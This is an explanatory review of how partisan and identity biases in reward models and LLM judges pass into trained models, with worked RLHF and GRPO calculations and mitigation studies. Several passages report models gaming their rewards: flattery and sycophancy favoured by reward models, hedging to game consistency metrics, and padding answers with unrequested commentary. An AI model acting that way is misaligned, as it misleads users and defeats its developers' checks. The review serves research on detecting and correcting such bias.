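In another experiment, Elle added descriptions of a person's background to the survey questions, or told the reward model to answer as a member of a particular group, and measured how the percentages for the answers changed. The constant can't affect this result either, because adding the same number to every answer's reward leaves those percentages unchanged. The effect sizes were small (0.06 to 0.15), and the descriptions did not reliably bring the rewards closer to the group's real opinions. Most of the data date from 2024, so newer reward models may respond more strongly.

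### Dialect as a hidden label

Dialect can also reveal identity. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American Language and mainstream American English. The models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts, and often gave them lower scores.

Later results are less clear. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) took reasoning problems from an existing benchmark that includes each problem in standard English and African American English, attached the same correct answer to both versions, and compared the rewards. The average difference was statistically significant for eight of ten reward models, but its direction varied by subject. Rewards were higher for the standard English version of algorithm problems (by 0.43 on average) and slightly higher for the African American English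 version of logic problems (by 0.08) and planning problems (by 0.14).

Elle concludes that reward models have an incoherent dialect bias. However, the dialect was in the prompt, so each score difference includes a free constant like the one in Demir and colleagues' first column. These constants may vary by subject while the reward models rank good and bad answers the same way in both dialects. Also scoring a wrong answer to each problem would distinguish between the two explanations.

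Elle also had reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to the same prompt, a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts scored 0.55 higher on average than those found only in standard English. So a reward model's scores for isolated words may not predict its scores for whole responses. This is a reason to test party labels in complete responses about a senator instead of testing the words "Democrat" and "Republican" alone.

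### Do the preferences come from the raters or the original language model?

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, the base model, on raters' choices. The reward model's preferences could come from the base model or from the raters.

Kumar and colleagues found evidence that reward models' identity preferences come from the preference data. They started from seven base models and asked the larger ones to compare responses before any preference training. Each of these had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, all the models had similar preferences, most clearly for "woman" over "man".

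Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the base model has a lasting influence on how a reward model scores answers. They gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the rewards for different one-word answers. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version. The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these kinds of words.

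To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even 100,000 did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

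These findings are compatible if preference training overrides the base model mainly where the data contain relevant examples. People on Reddit often mention who they are, so votes on their comments may strongly shape how a reward model scores phrases like "I am a woman". Few comparisons of AI responses involve whether freedom is better than love. If this explanation is right, the base model could strongly influence how a reward model treats politicians, because comparisons about their misconduct are probably rare in general preference data. But neither study tested the effect of political party, and Christian and colleagues tested values, not reactions to a person's identity.

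Preference data could also create a bias without any rater having a double standard. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, compared ten reward models with the choices of 12,515 visitors to a website that ranks things, people and concepts. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors were not a representative sample, but that alone is hard to accept as the reason for such a large difference. The researchers suspect that the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe responses that raters rejected, so the reward models learned to penalise the names themselves.

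The same could happen to a party. If responses about Republican politicians contained more insults or falsehoods, raters could reject them for good reasons and still train the reward model to give lower scores to any response that mentions a Republican. A model trained on those scores would tend to bring up Republicans less often, but would not necessarily be harsher on a Republican senator when a user asks about one.

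### The missing party test

No published study appears to have swapped a politician's party and measured how a reward model's preferences change. With open reward models, a researcher could describe 200 acts of misconduct and write three responses condemning each act and three excusing it, without naming a party. Scoring every response under Democratic, Republican and unlabelled prompts would take only 3,600 scores per reward model. The interaction contrast for each act would show whether the preference for condemnation depends on the politician's party. Christian and colleagues have published matched Llama and Gemma reward models, so the same test could also show whether any double standard changes with the base model when the raters' choices stay the same.

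## How does a double standard in the ratings reach the trained model?

A double standard in the ratings can shrink when developers fit the reward model, if raters from different parties have opposing biases that offset each other. It can then grow when developers train the policy, because training pushes the policy towards whichever response scores higher, even if the difference in scores is small.

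### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how serious it was that a senator billed the public for a private flight, and raters choose between a response that condemns the senator and one that excuses the conduct. 70% of the raters are Democrats and 30% are Republicans. Without a party label, every rater would pick each response half the time. The label shifts each rater by 1 logit (one unit of log-odds), towards condemning a senator from the other party and towards excusing one from their own. Each rater therefore picks the condemning response 73.1% of the time when the senator is from the other party and 26.9% of the time when the senator is from their own.

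"Condemn" wins this share of all comparisons:

Republican senator: 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 26.9% = 59.2%
Democratic senator: 0.7 × 26.9% + 0.3 × 73.1% = 40.8%

The reward model's input includes the senator's party, which is in the prompt, but not the rater's party. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The reward model can fit only the pooled share. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a share of 59.2% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.592 / 0.408) ≈ 0.37 in favour of "condemn". For the Democratic senator, the gap is 0.37 in favour of "excuse".

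When developers train the policy, a number called β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the frozen reference model. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

π(response) = π_ref(response) × e^(reward / β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the response and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two responses, this simplifies to

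odds of condemning after training = odds before × e^(reward gap / β)

If β is 0.1, the last term is e^3.7, or about 42. Starting from even odds, the trained model condemns the Republican senator with odds of about 42 to 1, or about 98% of the time, and the Democratic senator about 2% of the time. The raters condemned the Republican 18 percentage points more often than the Democrat, and training widens that gap to about 95 points.

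The table shows how often the policy condemns a Republican senator with other values of β and other mixes of raters. The corresponding rate for a Democratic senator is 100% minus the figure shown.

| Democrats / Republicans among raters | Raters choose "condemn" | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.5 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55 / 45 | 52% | 52% | 55% | 72% |
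| 60 / 40 | 55% | 55% | 59% | 86% |
| 70 / 30 | 59% | 59% | 68% | 98% |
| 100 / 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |

A balanced pool removes the double standard at any β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its even starting split, and at β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' shares exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this match requires both β = 1 and a reference model that gives the responses equal probability. They also consider training with no penalty, where the policy produces only the response that 51% of raters prefer, even if the reward model represents the 51–49 split perfectly. This happens because the training objective is to maximise the reward, not to give the minority's answer 49% of the time.

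### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that all members of a party lean equally, that the reward model fits their choices perfectly, that there are only two responses, and that training reaches the best possible policy. Real training usually stops earlier, which reduces the effect. If the other assumptions fail, the effect can be larger or smaller.

The starting point matters a great deal. Suppose the reference model condemns senators of either party 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, training raises this to 99.7% for the Republican and lowers it to 18% for the Democrat. If the reference model condemns both 99.9% of the time, the Democrat's figure falls only to 96%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. When the training pressure is weak, the change in how often a policy does something is approximately

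change ≈ p × (1 − p) × reward gap / β

where p is how often the reference model already does it. From an even start with β = 1, this gives 0.25 × 0.37, or about 9 percentage points, which matches the table. If p is 99%, the change is only 0.4 points. A partisan reward gap therefore has the most influence on acts about which the model was undecided.

The raters' views of the act itself also affect the result. Suppose that, without a party label, they would favour condemnation by 2 logits, or 88% of the time. With the same partisan leans as before, they prefer "condemn" in 89% of comparisons for the Republican and 80% for the Democrat. Both reward gaps now favour condemnation, by 2.05 and 1.37, so at β = 0.1 the policy condemns both senators almost every time. The double standard has disappeared from this choice, although it could return in a choice between a harsh condemnation and a mild one.

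A pool split evenly between Democrats and Republicans still produces biased ratings if one party's raters have a stronger double standard. If Democrats lean 1.5 logits toward "condemn" for a Republican senator and Republicans lean 0.5 logits away from it, "condemn" wins 60% of comparisons, slightly more than in the original example.

Developers can increase the reward gap by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. If three randomly chosen raters judge each pair, the 59% share becomes 64% and the gap grows from 0.37 to 0.56. At β = 0.5, the policy then condemns the Republican 75% of the time instead of 68%.

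*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that fitting one reward model to a mixed group of raters amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, this rule ranks each response by its average share of wins against the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to choose an option that would beat every other option head to head.

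Suppose there is also a "mild" response that calls the flight wrong but minor, and all raters rank the responses condemn, mild, excuse for an opponent and mild, excuse, condemn for a co-partisan. With 55% Democrats and a Republican senator, "condemn" beats each of the others 55% of the time. "Mild" beats "condemn" 45% of the time and "excuse" every time, for an average of 72.5%, so it gets the highest reward. It also gets the highest reward for a Democratic senator, with an average of 77.5%, so the top-scoring response is the same for both senators even though every rater has a double standard. Once one party supplies more than two thirds of the raters, the top-scoring responses differ. With 70% Democrats, "condemn" averages 70% for the Republican and "mild" 65%, while "mild" still wins for the Democrat.

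### Why one LLM judge is different from a mixed panel

In a balanced human panel, the Democrats' leniency towards Democratic senators offsets the Republicans' harshness. A larger panel helps only if it changes the balance, because hiring ten times as many raters from the same 70/30 pool just gives a more precise estimate of the same 59%.

When one LLM judge labels every comparison, no other raters offset its lean. If it leans as much as one of the Democratic raters, the result is the bottom row of the table. The result could be more extreme if the judge is more consistent than human raters. The Democratic raters in the example pick "condemn" for a Republican 73% of the time, but a judge with the same slight preference and no randomness would pick it every time. The Bradley-Terry formula can fit a 100% share only with an infinite reward gap, so fitting would keep widening the gap until something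 else stopped it.

Using several LLM judges restores some cancellation if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens. They set up ten judges by giving five open-weight models two different prompts each, and compared their choices with the correct answers in a benchmark of paired responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

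effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

The leading models were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading models raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because errors were much less similar across the two groups.

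Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

Neither study examined party labels, and judges can share errors for many reasons besides politics. Whether partisan errors cancel depends on whether the judges lean in the same direction. A Democratic and a Republican rater tend to err in opposite directions when they judge a senator, so their partisan errors can be negatively correlated, and such errors cancel more than independent ones. If LLM judges all lean the same way, adding more of them does not cancel the bias.

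This also affects the common precaution of keeping only the comparisons on which most judges agree. This filter would tend to discard the cases that divide the parties if the judges were a balanced panel of partisans, but to keep them if the judges were LLMs that share a lean.

### What GRPO removes and what it keeps

Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm converts their rewards into advantages:

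advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose that the reward model from the worked example also adds 1 point to every response about a Democratic senator. In a group with one "condemn" and one "excuse" response, the calculation is

| Prompt | Reward for "condemn" | Reward for "excuse" | Advantage of "condemn" | Advantage of "excuse" |
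|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican senator | 0.37 | 0.00 | +1 | −1 |
| Democratic senator | 1.00 | 1.37 | −1 | +1 |

The extra point has disappeared because subtracting the group average removes anything that all responses to a prompt share. But the algorithm still pushes the policy to condemn the Republican and excuse the Democrat. It never compares the two prompts, so it cannot detect that the verdicts conflict.

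The size of the gap is lost as well. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which response scored higher. A reward gap of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a gap of 10. This can exaggerate a double standard when a slight preference changes direction with the label, as it does here. It can also hide one. If the reward model favours "condemn" by 1.5 for a Republican and 0.7 for a Democrat, both prompts give "condemn" an advantage of +1.

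The effect is less simple in larger groups, because the responses differ in more than their verdicts. If differences in quality give the rewards a standard deviation of 1, a partisan gap of 0.37 shifts the advantages by about 0.36. The policy will then learn from both quality and party, but more from quality.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model may do little to limit how much of the double standard the trained model learns. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that with a typical penalty setting, such as the default of 0.04 in a popular Hugging Face training library, the trained model may mostly follow the rewards.

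In October 2026, Demir and colleagues reported using ordinary GRPO to train a model against the Skywork reward model, which had given responses a small bonus when scored under the racial or gendered prompt they were written for. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts whose conversations never mentioned people, to minimize its initial bias. They then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on pairs of prompts that differed only in an irrelevant mention of race or gender, with 16 responses to each prompt.

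Overall response quality improved, but the differences between groups grew. By the end, ordinary GRPO had produced the largest gap of any method tested on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. LLM judges gave its open-ended answers the lowest scores for keeping advice, tone and assumptions about a person's abilities the same for each group.

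The change in rewards during GRPO suggests the cause. To compare responses written for two groups, the researchers swapped the words for race or gender and scored both sets under the same prompt. The reward model scored the two sets about the same before GRPO but differently afterward, because the policy had learned to match the reward model's preferences for each group. Demir and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the reward model scores a warm tone higher for one group and a direct list higher for another. GRPO would then teach the policy to use both styles, depending on which group the prompt mentions.

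This is good evidence that a small label-dependent preference can spread from a reward model to a policy. However, it comes from one small policy and one reward model, and the low penalty coefficient (0.001) left the policy unusually free to follow the rewards. The LLM judges' agreement on individual answers was only fair after correcting for chance. A party label could also have a larger or smaller effect than race or gender.

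The deterioration didn't appear on every test. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the model looked less biased after ordinary GRPO than before it. Likewise, a developer who checked only whether a model picks the same option for both senators could miss a difference in how it writes about them.

### Reward models can exaggerate a pattern in the choices

In the worked example, the reward model reproduced the raters' 59% exactly. Research on writing style suggests that real reward models can differ from the raters' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. People and four reward models then chose between the responses in each pair.

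People slightly disliked these features, while a strong reward model clearly favored them. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Across all the features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness in more than half.

Patterns in the training data could have started this. When only one of two responses had a given feature, raters picked that response 54.4% of the time if the feature was jargon and 65.5% of the time if it was a list or similar structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learned to use such features as shortcuts when scoring responses. In ordinary training data, a response with more jargon may also show more expertise, so the raters could have been rewarding the expertise. When the researchers isolated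 the effect of jargon, the reward models still preferred it, but people did not.

A party label could become a shortcut in the same way, though none of the five features was political. At β = 0.5, the policy would condemn the Republican 82% of the time, up from 68%, if the reward model doubled the gap in the worked example from 0.37 to 0.75. Replacing reward models with LLM judges would not necessarily help. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

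Shapira and colleagues tested whether such reward gaps predict which way a policy moves. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest.

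This selection method can magnify even a tiny gap in reward. In the senator example, a policy that starts out equally likely to condemn or excuse either senator, and keeps the highest-scoring of four responses, would condemn the Republican unless all four responses excused the flight. It would condemn the Republican 94% of the time and the Democrat 6% of the time, however small the difference in reward. With real responses, differences in quality would weaken the effect.

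### Training on partisan feedback

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment with political feedback in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of the same model on preferences from simulated raters. One copy's raters were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. The models answered multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. Among a model's candidate answers to a question, a simulated Democrat preferred the one most popular with real Democrats to the one least popular with them, and a simulated Republican did the same based on real Republicans' answers. The researchers used direct preference optimization (β = 0.1), which uses no separate reward model.

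They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. The two copies gave different answers to 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B, averaged over five runs. Some of these differences could be random, since the researchers didn't train two copies on the same mix of raters for comparison. But in all 15 runs, the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave answers that were more popular with Democrats, which randomness is very unlikely to explain. With half as many passes through the data and a lower learning rate, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

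The effect sometimes spread to topics the raters had never judged. When Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole topic from training, such as foreign policy or economic policy, the Qwen copies still gave different answers to 34% to 40% of the questions on it. Mistral showed a consistent partisan shift mainly on economic policy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, the direction of the shift varied with the topic and the prompt's wording. If judgments of misconduct spread similarly, partisan ratings of a few well-known scandals might affect how a model judges other acts, but this would probably depend on the model.

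In further tests on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, increasing the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 50 raised the share of different answers from 21% to 33%, although the mix of parties stayed the same. Adding raters with the same views changes nothing in the idealised formula, but in practice it adds training examples, which probably move the policy further towards its final state.

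The copies' answers became more similar as the researchers gradually replaced each copy's own raters with raters drawn from the whole survey population. The share of answers that differed fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 16.9% with half of it pooled and 3.8% with all of it pooled. This fits the prediction that a shared pool removes most of the difference between the models, but the experiment had only one run per condition. Pooling also doesn't make the models fair, since two models trained by the same 70/30 pool would agree with each other and share its double standard.

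A company that trains a model on its own users' feedback may have a politically unbalanced pool of raters. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, which Törnberg and colleagues summarise, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers simulated models that learn from their own users. Small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback, because each model attracted users who pushed it further in the same direction.

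The training experiments used only synthetic feedback, with a deliberately extreme 90/10 split. The simulated raters had no opinions beyond their party's, which made the partisan signal stronger than it would be with real people. More importantly, the models' answers to political questions are evidence of slant, but the researchers didn't test whether either copy judged the same act differently when a politician's party changed.

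One exploratory part of the study comes closer to a label swap. Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, but this time every prompt stated the user's party. Mistral then answered about 19% to 24% of new questions differently for Democrats and Republicans, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 3% to 4%. This is sycophancy, because the label described the user. There was also only one run per model. But the result shows why balanced feedback may not be enough when the prompt contains a party label. The two sides' preferences cancel only if the model has to give everyone the same answer, and a party label lets it learn a separate answer for each party. In the senator example, the prompt names the politician's party, so the preferences have to balance separately for Democratic and Republican senators.

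## What reduces a double standard, and at what cost?

A developer can change how responses are rated or how the model is trained. The simplest remedy for ratings is to hide the senator's party, replacing "Republican senator" with "senator" before a rater, reward model or LLM judge reads the text. If the two versions of the case become identical, the label effect has to be zero on average. Hiding the party is more reliable than telling a judge to ignore it, an instruction that failed with the models that coded Austrian immigration statements.

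### Hiding the party

Hiding the label works only if nothing else in the text reveals the party. A senator's name, home state, allies or voting record can reveal it. To check, a developer can have a language model predict the party from the edited text. If about half the predictions are correct, the text reveals little about the party, but if 80% are correct, the judge may be inferring the party too.

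Removing more clues about party also removes information the judge sometimes needs. Without the party, a judge may not be able to tell whom a political post is criticising, or notice when a response gets a senator's party wrong.

Hiding the party from the judge keeps the judge from adding to a double standard, but doesn't specifically correct one the policy already has, because the policy is still shown the party in the user's prompt. Suppose the policy initially condemns the Republican 60% of the time and the Democrat 40%. The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of condemning by e^(gap / β), where the gap is in reward, and a judge that isn't shown the party applies the same gap to both senators. With a gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the rates rise to 92% and 83%. With no gap, they stay at 60% and 40%.

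### Scoring both versions and averaging

A developer can instead keep the party label, have the judge score each case once with each party, and use the average. If the flight gets a 7 for a Republican and a 5 for a Democrat, both senators get a 6. This doubles the number of calls to the judge, but it also measures how much the label changes each score, so the developer can send cases with large gaps to a person for review.

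With human raters, different people should judge the two versions. The developer can then add each choice to the training data under both labels, so that the label no longer predicts which response wins.

Like hiding the label, averaging has a problem when other details reveal the party. If a story says a senator chairs the Republican caucus, changing the senator's label from "Republican" to "Democrat" creates a contradiction, and the judge may lower its score for that reason. Averaging is also wrong when party is relevant, because it mixes the score for the real case with the score for a different one.

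### Balancing the raters

Balancing the panel by party leaves the label visible and relies on opposite biases to cancel. Equal numbers aren't always enough. Cancelling the label effects in the invented experiment on preference raters (−12 points among Democrats and +6 among Republicans) would take two Republicans for every Democrat:

(1/3) × (−12) + (2/3) × 6 = 0

But a panel with twice as many Republicans would probably also prefer more conservative answers about taxes or abortion, so correcting the double standard this way would introduce a political slant. Using that panel only for questions about politicians' conduct would limit the slant. The right mix could still differ between questions about flights and questions about hiring relatives, and the developer has to measure the label effects before choosing it. A balanced panel of LLM judges needs the same measurement, since judges from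 different companies often make the same mistakes.

Nobody appears to have tested hiding party labels or using party-balanced panels in preference training. The closest evidence comes from Törnberg and colleagues' experiment, in which pooling feedback from differently composed groups made two models more alike but not necessarily fair.

### Why shrinking the scores doesn't help

In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) propose a remedy for any bias that a developer can measure. They estimate how far a judge's scores move when an irrelevant feature changes, shrink the scores towards a central value, and add a little random noise. This guarantees that such a change will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen tolerance. In tests of four LLM judges on formatting and on how closely they followed their own scoring criteria,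 the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

For a tolerance of 0.5 points and a 1% failure rate, the guarantee requires the typical shift to be below 0.5 × √(0.01 / 2) ≈ 0.035 points. If a party label moves a score by two points, the scores would have to shrink by a factor of about 57, which squeezes a scale from 0 to 10 into less than 0.2 points. The difference between the scores for a trivial act and a grave one would shrink by the same factor, so party would matter as much as before relative to the act. GRPO would also undo the shrinking when it divides rewards by their standard deviation. The method may help a developer avoid overstating small differences on a leaderboard, but it is poorly suited to removing a partisan double standard from training.

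### Linking the two versions during training

Ordinary GRPO never compares a model's answers to the two versions of a prompt. Demir and colleagues tested four ways of adding that comparison for race and gender.

The most direct method, response matching, penalises the model when the two prompts lead to different probabilities for the next word. The trained model did well on multiple-choice tests, but its longer answers started out alike and then diverged. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, it mostly listed ordinary duties. For a female executive, it added championing gender inclusion and claimed that women excel at the job because of their empathy.

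The other three methods compare rewards instead of wording, so they don't penalise a harmless paraphrase. In the formulas below, x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are responses to them, and r is the reward. The function τ rewrites a response for the other prompt by swapping words such as "he" and "she".

Reward symmetrisation is a version of swap-averaging:

reward for y = ½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

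The invented reward model from the earlier example scored "condemn" 2.0 and "excuse" 0.5 for a Republican senator, and 3.0 and 2.3 for a Democrat. Averaging each answer's scores across the two parties gives 2.5 for "condemn" and 1.4 for "excuse", so the preference for condemning becomes 1.1 under both prompts, instead of 1.5 for the Republican and 0.7 for the Democrat.

However, averaging doesn't penalise a response for getting unequal rewards. Demir and colleagues point out that a response with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one with two rewards of 5. In their tests, symmetrisation reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the model added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender. They suspect that this commentary scores well under both prompts.

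Reward expectation matching penalises any difference between the average reward for responses to x (μ) and the average for responses to x′ (μ′):

loss = ½ (μ − μ′)²

In practice, the algorithm adjusts the reward of each response i to prompt x:

adjusted reward = standardised reward − α × (m − m′) × (rᵢ − m)

Here m is the average reward of the other responses to x, m′ is the average for x′, and α sets the strength of the correction. If responses to x score higher than responses to x′, the above-average responses to x lose credit and the below-average ones gain it. The opposite happens for x′, which brings the averages together.

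This method's weakness is that rewards under different prompts don't share a scale. Suppose a policy condemns and excuses both senators equally often, so it has no double standard. With the rewards above, its average reward is 1.25 for the Republican and 2.65 for the Democrat. To close that gap, the correction favours "condemn" for the Republican and "excuse" for the Democrat, which pushes a fair policy towards a double standard.

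Transformed reward expectation matching avoids this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt:

loss = ½ [average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′))]² + ½ [average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y))]²

Suppose the policy condemns the Republican 80% of the time and the Democrat 40%. Under the Republican prompt, the responses written for the Republican average 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7, and those written for the Democrat average 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, a gap of 0.6. Under the Democratic prompt, the averages are 2.58 and 2.86, a gap of 0.28 in the other direction. In this example, both gaps disappear only when the policy condemns the two senators equally often. The method still can't detect a difference between two kinds of response that the reward model scores the same.

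### What the training achieved

On prompts that didn't mention race or gender, the reward model rated responses from all four methods about as highly as those from ordinary GRPO. LLM judges gave the transformed method the highest scores for treating groups alike in open-ended answers. Its remaining failures were mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers, not different advice.

None of the methods fully preserved the even treatment the model showed before GRPO. On yes-or-no decisions such as approving a loan, the gap between groups still grew, but more slowly. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 narrowed the gap but lowered response quality and the judges' scores.

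Training for equal treatment could also make a model ignore differences that matter. Demir and colleagues tested this by adding prompts where race or gender was relevant and applying the correction only where it wasn't. Answers to the relevant prompts stayed close to their original quality, while under ordinary GRPO they got worse. But the model trained with the transformed method answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required different treatment, and its gap on yes-or-no decisions was as large as under ordinary GRPO.

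The evidence on open-ended answers is weaker for double standards than for stereotypes, because each LLM judge saw only one response and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other prompt.

### Adapting the methods to party

The word swap would need new rules to exchange "Democratic" and "Republican" without changing "democratic elections", just as Demir and colleagues protected phrases such as "Black Friday". Their swap also leaves names unchanged, so a party version would make "Ronald Reagan, a Republican" false. The reward model might penalise the error, and the method would count the penalty as an effect of party. Training on invented politicians would avoid much of this problem. A language model could write more natural swaps, but this would cost more and might introduce partisan changes of its own.

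Deciding when party is relevant would be harder. Under a written policy, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 1,737 of Demir and colleagues' 2,582 prompt pairs as calling for the same answer, 379 as calling for different answers, and 466 as allowing either. A language model with a double standard might find relevant context more often for one party's politicians, so people from both parties should check its labels. The final test should also compare the two answers side by side, on acts that weren't in the training data.

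### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues trained a model directly on political material. Their benchmark has 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked the model to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong in turn, with five kinds of prompt for each description, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers.

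To score sentiment consistency, an LLM judge checks both answers in a pair for uneven rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective sourcing. To score helpfulness consistency, it rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. A model can easily game either measure alone. It can be consistent but unhelpful by hedging about everything, or helpful but uneven in its rhetoric by writing enthusiastic propaganda for whichever side the user names.

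The name "helpfulness consistency" is slightly misleading, because the metric averages the scores of individual answers. A model that fully helps one side and half-helps the other scores 75%, the same as a model that helps both sides at the 75% level. A score near 100% leaves little room for a gap between the sides.

The training used about 1,000 prompts, half for each goal. On the helpfulness prompts, the reward ranged from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct, thoughtful answer. The sentiment prompts asked the model to "tell me about" a controversial topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. The training judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed the new answer on a scale between them, and the reward was

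reward = balance points × helpfulness points

An answer in the middle of the scale earned 4 balance points, one slightly to either side earned 2, and one at either end earned 1. A helpful answer earned 3 helpfulness points, an evasive one earned 1, and a broken one earned 0. The total was the product of the two scores, so a balanced, helpful answer got 12. A helpful answer with a slight slant got 6, more than the 4 for a balanced but evasive one, so the model couldn't do well by evading the question.

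Phan and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The table compares it with three commercial models of the time. They also tested one of the three with the instructions on political balance that Anthropic gives Claude on its website.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
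| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The instructions made Claude's answers more consistent but less helpful, by about the same amount. The training improved both.

The gains carried over to tests that the model hadn't trained for. One test estimated how the model valued the lives of people with 13 political orientations, relative to moderates, from its choices between outcomes affecting different numbers of people. The values typically differed from equality by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards. This test comes closest to measuring a partisan double standard, because a better result means only that people's political orientation matters less, though it involves no judgment of conduct. On the paired requests from Anthropic's *Measuring political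 bias in Claude* (2025), the share of pairs that the model handled evenly rose from 82% to 98%. Its policy preferences also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump is at +9.7.

### Does this training remove a double standard?

Paired subjects such as Planned Parenthood and the National Rifle Association, or Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz, are counterparts, but they have done different things. Honest answers about how bad each one is could differ in evidence and tone, so 100% sentiment consistency isn't clearly the right goal.

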